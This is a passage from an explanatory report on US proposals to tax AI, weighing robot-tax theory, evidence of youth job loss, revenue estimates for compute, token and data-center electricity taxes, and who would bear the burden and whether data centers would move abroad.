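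In Costinot and Werning's approach, the tax should be higher when each dollar spent on a technology widens the wage gap more. Factory robots are expensive, whereas the retailer's model does the work of 100 clerks for $20 a day. If AI like that sharply lowered clerks' pay across the country, the best percentage rate could be much higher for AI than for robots. Nobody has yet measured these effects well enough to calculate that rate.

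Neither model includes Johnson's main concern, which is what happens to people between jobs. In Costinot and Werning's model, labor markets are competitive and everyone who wants to work at the going wage can. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, routine workers earn less but do not lose years looking for a new career. The economist Martin Beraja and a co-author studied the pace of automation itself and reached the bolder conclusion that a government should tax automation enough to halve its pace. They calculated that workers would benefit as much as from a permanent 4 percent rise in consumption, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). A displaced worker may need months to retrain and may be unable to borrow in the meantime, and a company buying a machine has no reason to consider that.

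This is the best support in economics for Johnson's position. But a tax that halved the pace of automation in 2022 would not necessarily slow automation by AI as much. If AI gets cheaper much faster than robots did, the same delay would require a much higher tax, and the country would give up more by waiting.

### Whether there is job loss to slow

A tax meant to slow job losses does little good if AI is causing few of them. In a July 2026 interview (Wong 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*), Johnson said it was too early to know for sure, but he expected AI to replace many people who do routine work. Goldman Sachs estimated in April that AI was reducing US payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, according to Moneywise. That is 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.12 percent of a workforce of 160 million.

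The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their 2025 study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had reported a relative decline of 13 percent. Some of these young people had probably found jobs in other occupations, so the newer figure does not mean that AI had put 19 percent of them out of work.

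Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both findings would fit companies keeping their current staff and recruiting fewer beginners.

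Canadian data suggest that AI may not be the only cause of weaker hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a weak economy could explain.

Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced openings for some young workers, but there is little evidence in them that it has caused many layoffs. They are less informative about whether good jobs are turning into bad ones. If a graduate who would have become a programmer now delivers groceries, total employment does not change, but Johnson would count this as the loss he predicted.

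The findings also raise doubts about the case for a temporary robot tax. Rebelo and colleagues would protect older workers who can no longer change occupation and let the young adapt by choosing other careers. So far the young have lost the most, and the careers they chose, such as programming, were ones people had told them were safe. If AI keeps moving into work that requires judgment, young people may not know what else to train for, and the model's reason for ending the tax weakens.

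### Acting before the evidence is in

Johnson argues that waiting for stronger evidence could do harm. He told Curran that governments let social media companies grow, assuming any problems could be fixed later, but by then many people were addicted and the companies were powerful enough to resist. Tawil (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise argues that there is reason to start acting without knowing which forecast of AI's effect on work is right. Some harm is also hard to undo. Congress can repeal a tax in a year, but a 22-year-old who misses out on a first job in a profession may never enter it.

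The Reason Foundation replies that even changes that look rapid in hindsight happen gradually, which gives people time to retrain or start businesses. It thinks supporters of the tax greatly overestimate how well they can predict the future. The Census figures partly support this reply, since most companies did not use AI in May. But Johnson claims that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies, and the experience of slower ones cannot refute that. A stronger reply is that an early tax would also delay useful AI, and that a tax Congress calls temporary may last. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the government has a reason to break its promise to end the tax.

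As a compromise, Rajan suggests setting a token tax low at first, so that it does not impede the spread of AI, and raising it gradually as the government learns from experience. Casar's bill does something similar by tying its rate to unemployment. In *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, Casar says the tax should slow job loss as well as pay for new jobs.

A tax that starts low will not delay automation much. At 3 percent of the full price, it would delay the retailer's switch by about 16 days if prices were halving every year. It would give the government a working system for collecting the tax, so Congress could raise the rate quickly if layoffs began. But by then the software might cost $8,000, and Congress would have to choose between a rate near 2,000 percent and some other way of helping the bookkeeper.

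## How much money it would raise

A 3 percent tax would hardly delay the bookkeeper's replacement, but it would bring in some money. The amount equals the tax rate multiplied by the base, and the base shrinks as the rate rises:

revenue = t × B(t)

The tax raises its rate times what customers still spend, before tax, once they have to pay it. A furniture retailer that spends $20 a day on tokens would pay $2 a day under a 10 percent tax if it kept buying the same amount, and $1.80 if it cut its use by a tenth. Economists call the $2 figure static because it ignores any change in behavior. It is the most a 10 percent rate could raise from that $20 of spending.

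### The bases in 2026

The largest tax base is technology companies' spending on data centers and equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made about $97 billion of capital investments in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections put the total above $800 billion for 2026, in line with the companies' own guidance. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, not counting Oracle. Congress could not tax all of this spending as AI computing, because the totals include data centers abroad and other investments such as Amazon's warehouses.

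AI sales are a smaller base and harder to add up, because some of the biggest sellers report them together with other products. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft Azure's grew 48 percent, but both businesses also sell ordinary storage and computing. The calculations below assume $100 billion of taxable AI sales. If the true figure were $200 billion, the tax would raise twice as much.

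Electricity is the smallest tax base. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023 and projected that they would use 325 to 580 billion in 2028. Steady growth toward those figures would put 2026 use between about 254 and 360 billion. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 300 billion kilowatt-hours would cost $24 billion.

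| Base in 2026 | Size | Yield at 1 percent | At 3 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of five technology companies | $800 billion | $8 billion | $24 billion | $80 billion |
| AI sales (assumed) | $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Data center electricity | $24 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.72 billion | $2.4 billion |

Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on sales, and Casar's bill starts at the same rate. Weinberg proposed a 10 percent tax on token charges. The AI Daily Brief describes that rate as roughly equal to what employers already pay in payroll taxes.

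The Treasury would keep somewhat less than the table shows. A profitable company that absorbed the tax could deduct it from its taxable income. At the 21 percent corporate rate, that deduction would cost the Treasury up to 21 cents of each dollar the tax raised.

### Measured against the income tax and a basic income

A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise $3 billion a year. The individual income tax, which raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, brings in that much in about ten hours. Together, all three taxes at 10 percent would raise about $92 billion a year, or 3.6 percent of what the income tax raises.

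These taxes would raise far too little to fund a basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. The $92 billion would give each of them about $28 a month, and the 3 percent tax on AI sales would give them less than $1. To cover the full cost, Congress would have to tax the five companies' capital spending at 405 percent, and they would not keep spending $800 billion at that rate. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that paying every person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

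These figures fit Korinek's judgment that the tax would raise only "a little bit of money". Albrecht, who quotes him, adds that a tax on a narrow base needs very high rates to raise substantial revenue, and that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. Doubling the rate would therefore roughly quadruple the loss and at most double the revenue.

Whether $92 billion is a small sum depends on how Congress wants to spend it. It would fund a large public employment program, with about 1.2 million jobs at $80,000 each. The $3 billion from AI sales alone would fund 37,500 jobs.

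### Checking the published estimates

Salinas projects that her electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $1.76 billion a year, Thomson Reuters reports. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, exactly the laboratory's estimate for 2023, so her projection seems to leave out three years of rapid construction. If data centers use 254 to 360 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the tax would raise $2.5 billion to $3.6 billion, or slightly less after exempting those of 1 megawatt or smaller.

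Revenue would keep growing with the industry. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of American data centers by 2032. If those data centers ran at full power all year, they would use about 1.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, and the tax on them would be $16 billion. That is nine times Salinas's projection, but less than 1 percent of what the income tax raises today.

Cuban's estimate also holds up if the tax doesn't change how many tokens people use. He expects a charge of under 50 cents per million tokens to raise around $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. *Taxing the Machine*, a Substack essay by ranbeer, puts the market for models sold through programming interfaces at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. Charging 50 cents per million on all of them would raise $9 billion a year. Some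 of those tokens must have gone to customers abroad, whom the United States might not tax, but use has probably grown since.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that customers bought through the marketplace OpenRouter, reports a median cost of 73 cents per million tokens. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would equal 68 percent of that cost, so customers might buy fewer tokens.

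The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill to deny data centers bonus depreciation would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. The foundation expects the bill to raise little in the long run because it mostly moves tax payments to earlier years.

A model cited by the Cato Institute gives a rough sense of what a tax on data center receipts like Wyden's could raise. The model, by state tax specialist Jared Walczak, assumes a $1 billion data center with $220 million in yearly revenue and a pretax profit of 15 percent, or $33 million. A 3 percent tax on that revenue would raise $6.6 million a year. A trillion dollars' worth of such data centers would owe $6.6 billion a year, a modest sum for the Treasury but a fifth of the operators' pretax profit.

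Walczak calculates that existing taxes take from 24 percent of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would take all the remaining profit in Santa Clara. An operator there would have good reason to build in Charlotte instead, but the federal government would collect the same $6.6 million. The federal tax base would shrink only if the operator built abroad or did not build at all.

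### How far use would fall

Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity, ε, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1 percent. If sellers pass on the whole tax and the elasticity stays constant, the base is

B(t) = B₀ × (1 + t)^(−ε)

where B₀ is the base without the tax. Estimates of ε for AI differ enormously. In the OpenRouter data, a model that costs 10 percent less gets only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which implies an elasticity of about 0.06. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run elasticity "just above one". The table uses 0.06 as the weak response and 1.1 as the strong one, starting from $100 billion of AI sales.

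| Tax rate | Fall in use, weak response | Revenue, weak response | Fall in use, strong response | Revenue, strong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | $1.0 billion | 1.1 percent | $1.0 billion |
| 3 percent | 0.2 percent | $3.0 billion | 3.2 percent | $2.9 billion |
| 10 percent | 0.6 percent | $9.9 billion | 10 percent | $9.0 billion |
| 100 percent | 4 percent | $96 billion | 53 percent | $47 billion |
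| 1,000 percent | 13 percent | $866 billion | 93 percent | $72 billion |

The weak response probably understates how much customers would cut their use if prices rose. The OpenRouter figure compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so customers may use them heavily despite the price. It does not show what the same customers would do if the same model cost more. The weak response is also implausible at high tax rates, since a bank facing a 1,000 percent tax would run an open-weight model on its own machines. The strong response could overstate the effect of a tax on all AI services if it partly reflects customers switching between models. But customers have more ways to adjust over several years than in the short run.

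With the strong response, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(ε − 1), which is 1,000 percent here. Even at that rate, the tax raises $72 billion, about 2 percent of the cost of the basic income, and eliminates most of the market. With the same response, Cuban's charge would raise about $5 billion instead of $9 billion.

Capital spending can also change for reasons unrelated to tax. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Under a 10 percent tax, that delay would have cost the Treasury $500 million this year. The tax would add $22 billion to the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was already negative $42.4 billion over the past year, so the company would have to borrow more, build less, or lease data centers that someone else owns. Big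 technology companies increasingly lease, so a tax on only their own spending would miss some of the investment in data centers.

### Slowing AI or raising money

In an August post for the Tax Policy Center, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon argue that a tax on AI can slow it sharply or raise substantial revenue, but not both. They add that slowing AI also means losing some of the growth it would have brought.

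The table shows this conflict between raising revenue and reducing AI use at high rates. A 100 percent tax raises $96 billion if customers hardly respond, but then AI use falls only 4 percent. If customers respond strongly, AI use falls by more than half and the tax raises $47 billion. The conflict is mild at 10 percent, because the tax raises between $9 billion and $10 billion either way. Congress could therefore predict the revenue from a low tax fairly well without knowing whether the tax would slow automation at all.

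Patel and Gordon find that a tax on training discourages training, and that its base shrinks as developers learn to train with less computing. A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A tax on windfall profits would avoid these problems, but they think such profits are hard to capture and that any real revenue may be years away. They worry more about a "fiscal illusion", in which Congress passes a narrow AI tax and believes it has solved a problem that only broader taxes on capital income can fix.

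In October, Patel followed the post with *Taxing artificial intelligence: What's on the table, and what's at stake* (2026), a Brookings review of the AI tax proposals written with Aparna Mathur.

### Revenue when AI replaces workers

Supporters reply that if AI replaces many workers, AI sales will grow and the tax base will be far larger than it is today. If it doesn't, they argue, the country will not need much money to help displaced workers. Casar's rate also rises with unemployment for this reason.

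The tax base could grow fast. If AI sales of $100 billion doubled every year, they would reach $1.6 trillion in 2030. A 3 percent tax would then raise $48 billion, and a 10 percent tax would raise $160 billion. The larger sum could fund a large jobs program or pay every adult about $49 a month. To pay every adult $1,000 a month with a 10 percent tax, AI sales would have to reach $32 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy.

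AI sales do not rise in step with the number of workers AI replaces, so the cheaper the AI, the less of the lost tax revenue a tax on those sales would recover. Suppose AI takes over the work of a million people who earn $60,000 a year each, and costs employers half as much, or $30 billion a year. At 15.3 percent for payroll tax and about 10 percent for income tax, the Treasury would lose about $15 billion a year on those workers' wages, at least until they find other work. A 10 percent tax on AI sales would recover $3 billion of that. If the AI cost only a tenth as much as the workers, the same tax would recover $0.6 billion.

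Replacing workers with AI would increase corporate income tax revenue if employers kept the savings as taxable profit. If the AI cost half the workers' pay, employers would save about $35 billion, including their share of payroll tax, and owe roughly $7 billion in tax on it. If the AI cost a tenth of the workers' pay, they would owe about $12 billion. This supports relying on the corporate income tax, provided the profits are taxable. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that put effective federal rates at 1.4 percent for Amazon, 2.4 percent for Microsoft, 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet, far below the statutory rate of 21 percent. Those four companies and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, nearly as much as a 10 percent tax on $800 billion of capital spending would raise. Not all of the breaks were related to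 AI, and some only postpone tax.

Existing taxes would also collect much of the gain from growth. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026), a Yale Budget Lab study, projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, a 3.3 percent increase, though less if income shifts toward lightly taxed capital. If a new tax raised $48 billion but reduced that gain by a tenth, the lost revenue would offset almost half of what the tax collected.

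### AI and the federal debt

Patel and Gordon consider the national debt a more certain danger than mass unemployment. They rely on the paper by Dynan and colleagues, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in July. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues add four AI scenarios to that projection, without saying how likely each one is.

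| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 percent of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126 percent |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | About 126 percent |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126 percent |

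AI slows the rise in debt in every scenario but never stops it. Little of the improvement comes from taxes. In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of them. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, for instance because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with prices. Dynan and colleagues warn that these savings may not happen, since Congress has usually let most other spending grow with the economy.

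Patel and Gordon write that debt falls most when AI puts people out of work and increases inequality. The table supports only the link to inequality, because debt is just as low in the scenario where inequality rises and nobody loses a job.

The last scenario shows how much it matters how capital is taxed. AI adds twice as much growth as in the other scenarios, but debt falls no further than in the middle two. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government taxes ordinary new investments at about 10 percent and other capital income, such as unusually high profits, at 28 percent. Averaging the two gives 19 percent, which they reduce to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the extra income went to both workers and investors in the top fifth and the government taxed it at that group's average rate of 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 percentage points, to about 81 percent of GDP, instead of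 by 49 points.

At the AI industry's present scale, an AI tax would reduce the debt much less. If all three taxes raised $92 billion a year, and that sum grew with the economy, they would lower the debt by about 9 percentage points of GDP after 30 years, assuming interest rates roughly matched growth. This comparison somewhat understates the AI tax's potential effect, because AI sales would be many times larger than $100 billion if AI enlarged the economy by 35 percent.

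Other forecasts are more hopeful about debt. In the Yale Budget Lab's most optimistic case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). Economists from Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the savings (Bove, *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, 2026).

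Patel and Gordon would raise money by taxing capital income more fully. Their options include raising rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and ending the rule that wipes out income tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. They also mention a wealth tax and a broad consumption tax. These taxes would reach AI profits without requiring Congress to define AI, but they would still involve a tradeoff between revenue and growth. Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving and investment, and to reduce them more if other countries do not raise their own taxes.

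## What it would cost AI users and innovation

A tax that raises $10 billion takes at least $10 billion from somebody. The money could come from data center owners, AI developers, the businesses that use their models, or those businesses' customers and workers. If the tax also stops useful projects, the country's total loss is larger than the revenue raised.

### From the data center to the sofa

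Suppose a data center operator owes a $10 tax on computing that costs $100 to supply. The operator, the model developer and the furniture retailer each set their prices 20 percent above their costs.

| Seller | Costs without the tax | Price without the tax | Price with the tax | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center operator | $100 | $120 | $132 | $12.00, or 10 percent |
| Model developer | $120 for computing, $80 for everything else | $240 | $254.40 | $14.40, or 6 percent |
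| Furniture retailer | $240 for AI, $1,760 for everything else | $2,400 | $2,417.28 | $17.28, or 0.7 percent |

The government collects $10, but the retailer's customers pay $17.28 more because each company applies its markup to the tax. The percentage increase shrinks at each step because computing makes up a smaller share of the product.

Albrecht compares a compute tax to a 10 percent tariff on car parts, which he says becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. If the government collects the tax only once and companies keep the same percentage markups, the tax cannot grow like that. But if it collected 10 percent at each of three sales, the computing in the final product would cost 33 percent more. The size of the problem therefore depends largely on whether Congress taxes the same computing repeatedly, as Casar's bill might.

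Competition can also limit the increase. If the retailer's rivals raise their prices by only $14.40, it will struggle to charge $17.28 more. If no company can add a markup to the tax, customers pay $10 more.

The operator has to absorb the tax when it cannot raise its price, perhaps because a rival in Canada does not owe the tax, or because the supply of chips is fixed for now. For example, an operator might rent out all its chips at $2.50 an hour each, the highest price at which it can keep them all busy, and spend 50 cents an hour running each one. If a tax adds 25 cents an hour to that cost, raising the price would leave some chips idle, so the operator does better to keep charging $2.50 and earn 25 cents less per chip each hour.

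When customers compete for scarce chips, much of a new tax comes out of the chip owners' profits at first. Customers bear more of it later, as lower profits lead companies to build fewer data centers. The market for AI chips in 2026 somewhat fit this description. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

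Data center operators can pass the cost on sooner through their contracts. When Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity in July, the law firm Williams Mullen advised customers as well as operators to check how the tax might affect their contracts (*Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026).

### Whether workers would pay through lower wages

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) expects workers to bear much of the burden of a tax on capital in the long run, even if owners pay at first. His argument covers capital in general, which includes machines and buildings as well as data centers. He was replying to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that AI would make a worldwide tax on capital necessary.

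Albrecht assumes that people invest only if they can earn some minimum return, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after wear and tear, and otherwise spend their money. If investors insist on keeping $5 a year from a $100 machine and the government takes 20 percent of the return, the machine has to earn $6.25. Investors stop replacing old machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. They then get their $5 again, and employers pay more for machines.

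On Albrecht's assumptions, taxing capital hurts workers more as machines take over more of the work. An employer might sell $100 of goods, spend $60 on wages and $40 on machines, and be unable to raise its prices. If machines cost 5 percent more, it spends $42 on them and has $58 left for wages, a fall of 3.3 percent. If AI has already raised spending on machines to $70, the same increase cuts wages from $30 to $26.50, a fall of nearly 12 percent.

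Trammell and Patel agree that production has until now required both workers and machines. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so capital earns less as it accumulates, and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labor in the US economy. But they expect advanced AI and robots to remove the need for human labor. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and the gap between the richest and everyone else would keep growing unless governments taxed capital steeply.

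Albrecht's mechanism would not work in that world. If each robot produces $10 a year regardless of how many there are, making robots scarcer does not raise that amount. An owner who pays $2 in tax keeps $8 and cannot recover the $2 from wages, because workers earn hardly any. Owners may then save less, which would slow growth. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would be much more inefficient than it is today, because saving would then drive growth, but they would accept that inefficiency to limit inequality.

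The two sides therefore differ over how easily machines will replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies increase their ratio of machines to workers when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines.

| How well machines replace workers | Elasticity of substitution | Labor's share of income | Who bears a tax on capital in the long run |
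|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and workers need each other, as most studies find | Below 1 | Does not collapse as capital accumulates | Workers, if savers insist on a fixed return |
| Machines do many more jobs but still need people | Above 1 | Falls, perhaps to 30 percent | Workers, on the same condition, and investment falls more |
| Machines can do everything, or remain worth adding without limit | Infinite, or above 1 with returns that always stay high enough | Falls toward zero | Mostly owners, with slower growth |

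Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel skip the middle case, which could last a long time. He also doubts that it will always be worth adding more machines. If better chips cut the value of old ones by 30 percent a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new chip has to earn 33 percent a year, forever. Trammell and Patel also cite a 30 percent loss for this kind of chip. At that rate, a chip would be worth about a third of its original price after three years, yet the cost of renting an H100 rose. Chips may not become obsolete as quickly as Albrecht supposes, at least while they are scarce.

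Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that labor's share of income falls toward zero in every standard model of automation if automation goes far enough. This makes the outcome less unusual than Albrecht suggests, but doesn't establish when it would happen.

Albrecht has the better argument for an economy that still needs workers. He is less convincing when he says that taxing capital would fail to help workers even after labor's share of income had nearly vanished. People with almost no wages have little to lose and could gain from payments funded by the tax. His argument about the nearer future assumes that saving responds to taxes much more than Acemoglu and his co-authors estimate. If their estimate is right, owners would bear more of the tax. That argument also treats all capital alike. The economist Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo concluded in the early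 19th century that new machinery could lower wages even while total output rose. If data centers had that effect, taxing them might raise some wages.

A compute tax of the size under discussion would have little effect on wages. American workers earn roughly $18 trillion a year. If they bore all of a $10 billion tax, their pay would fall by about 0.06 percent, or $45 a year for someone who earns $80,000.

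Trammell and Patel's argument also gives little support to an American compute tax. They want countries to coordinate a tax on all capital, because owners could otherwise move their robots to the country with the lowest tax. In a note added in January, they accepted that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving, though it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. In the June interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell suggested that a government could use a broad tax, possibly on consumption, to buy shares in AI companies for the public. Albrecht also prefers a broad consumption tax, so the two sides agree more on current policy than their forecasts suggest.

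### Hospitals and small businesses

Restrepo objects that a compute tax would raise the price of drug research and weather forecasts along with other uses of AI. "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" he asked the Journal. The objection is especially strong for nonprofit hospitals. One that spends $1 million a year on AI to read scans would pay up to $100,000 more under a 10 percent tax. Unlike a company, it could not deduct the extra cost from taxable income, and it would owe nothing if Congress taxed profits instead.

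ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a June column for a South Korean newspaper, argues that large technology companies can absorb higher AI costs but small businesses often cannot. Small businesses also have fewer ways to avoid a tax, since a corner shop, unlike a bank, cannot run its own model. The exemptions for small data centers in Wyden's and Salinas's proposals would not help small businesses much, because they usually buy AI from large providers.

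Many small businesses would pay little under the tax. A business with five employees who each earn $50,000 and an AI bill of $200 a month would pay $240 a year at a 10 percent rate. It already pays $19,125 in payroll tax, so a 1.3 percent cut in that bill would offset the new tax. Arnold's swap could therefore leave a small business with many employees and little AI use better off, while a start-up with two founders and a $100,000 AI bill would be worse off.

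Falling AI prices limit the tax's harm to users, just as they limit how much it slows automation. If the price of AI halves every year, a 10 percent tax makes buyers wait about 50 days longer to get the same price. A rate high enough to save bookkeepers' jobs would seriously burden hospitals. Exempting business use, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, would avoid that burden but would also exempt every company that replaces its clerks with AI.

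### Inventions that other people use

The Reason Foundation calls AI a foundational technology, meaning one that inspires many later inventions. A tax on computing can therefore hurt people who never buy computing themselves. Suppose a drug company needs $1 million of computing for a project that would earn it $1.05 million, and other researchers would learn things worth $500,000 from the results. A 10 percent tax raises the cost to $1.1 million, so the company cancels the project. The country loses a net benefit of $550,000, and the Treasury collects no tax from the project.

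Albrecht goes further, suggesting that the best tax on computing may be negative, meaning a subsidy. He relies on the economist Arthur Pigou's principle that a government should tax an activity by the amount it harms others, or subsidize it by the amount it benefits them. With each chip a company makes, the industry may learn how to make the next one more cheaply. Buyers of computing also encourage better chips, which help inventors the chipmaker never had in mind.

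But Albrecht doesn't recommend a subsidy. Nvidia may keep most of what it learns to itself, and he distrusts arguments about side effects because people can use them to defend almost any policy. Pigou's principle also requires counting harms, such as higher electricity prices or the months a displaced clerk spends looking for work. The benefits to others come largely from research, and other companies learn very little from the retailer's 10,000 emails a day. Congress could therefore tax routine use and support research separately, though it would have to tell the two apart.

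Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill to deny data centers bonus depreciation would make the economy less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run, or under $16 billion a year in an economy of about $31 trillion. That loss is small for the country but large compared with what the bill would raise. Allowing for slower growth lowers their ten-year revenue estimate from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion, and the government loses money every year from 2033 to 2036. This is a strong objection to Warner's bill, but a tax on receipts or tokens would keep raising money.

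### Whether data centers would move abroad

Lautz and colleagues also warn that Warner's and Wyden's proposals could drive data centers overseas, because neither covers foreign ones. Albrecht expects a compute tax to push model training to places such as Canada and the Gulf states. A company could escape the tax by moving its computing abroad if Congress taxes AI where the computing happens, but not if it taxes AI where the customer is.

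| Customer | Data center | Tax by place of computing | Tax by place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Ohio | Applies | Applies |
| Ohio | Canada | Does not apply | Applies |
| Germany | Ohio | Applies | Does not apply |
| Germany | Canada | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A tax based on where the computing happens makes American data centers more expensive for customers everywhere, so an operator can save money by moving to Canada. If the tax is based on where the computing is used, moving the servers doesn't reduce the tax on sales to American customers, and American exports go untaxed.

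Wyden and Salinas would tax computing based on where it happens, except under Wyden's rule for data centers in space. If an operator claimed its satellite was foreign, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would apply a withholding tax to American customers' payments. Congress could apply the same rule to servers in Canada. The staff suggest first considering whether America's lead in data centers and non-tax barriers would keep operators from leaving anyway.

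Most evidence on how taxes affect where data centers are built comes from the states. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimated that 30 percent of data center construction in Georgia happened because of the state's sales tax exemption. The estimate was based on state records on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, along with national construction data. A 2022 study had assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90 percent, a figure taken from Virginia that matched what industry representatives said.

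Even 30 percent is a large response. If the exemption lowers the price of equipment by about 7 percent, each percentage point of that reduction accounts for about 4 percent of construction. But a company that leaves Georgia can build in Alabama. Similarly, the Tax Foundation says Wyoming could lose data centers to Nebraska or Iowa if it charged sales tax on their equipment. A company would have to build abroad to avoid a federal tax.

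It would also give up other advantages. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, attributes northern Virginia's position as the world's largest data center market to its fiber network, cheap and reliable energy, available land and nearby customers, as well as a tax incentive.

In *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry group, estimates the effect of a 25 percent chip tariff that raises the cost of data centers by 15.6 percent. CCIA expects that companies would cancel, delay or relocate about 20 percent of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030, including moves abroad. The share would be 10 percent for giant companies that pay from their own cash and 40 percent for developers that rely on borrowing.

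These percentages are CCIA's own judgments, and its members have an interest in high estimates. CCIA also assumes that buyers would pay nearly the whole tariff, although it reports that Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent, which would let Nvidia absorb some of it. Even so, CCIA's figures suggest only a modest response to a low tax. Wyden's tax at 2 percent would add about 2 percent to the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt data center, and by CCIA's method, an increase of that size would affect around 4 percent of planned construction.

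Virginia's new electricity tax on data centers is a weak test of the industry's threats to leave. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, technology companies had long protected their tax breaks there by threatening to go elsewhere. By 2026 other states were considering restrictions of their own, and Democrats in the Virginia Senate bet that the threat was no longer credible. The tax also covers some power that operators generate themselves, so they cannot easily avoid it by running their own generators. The test is weak because the law that created the tax, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), applies it only until July 2028, and few companies would move a building that should last for decades to avoid two years of tax.

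Lincicome (2026), in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is*, fears that blocked data centers would go overseas and that local governments could lose a lot of tax revenue. He cites an estimate by the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, that a typical homeowner in Loudoun County, Virginia, would pay about $5,800 a year more in property tax without data centers.

But Lincicome was writing about bans on construction, and he expects companies to keep building in the United States without state subsidies. Losing an exemption from a 7 percent sales tax would cost a data center's owner nearly three times as much as Wyden's tax at 2 percent. If companies would stay after losing the exemption, Wyden's tax is unlikely to drive many abroad.

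### Competition with China

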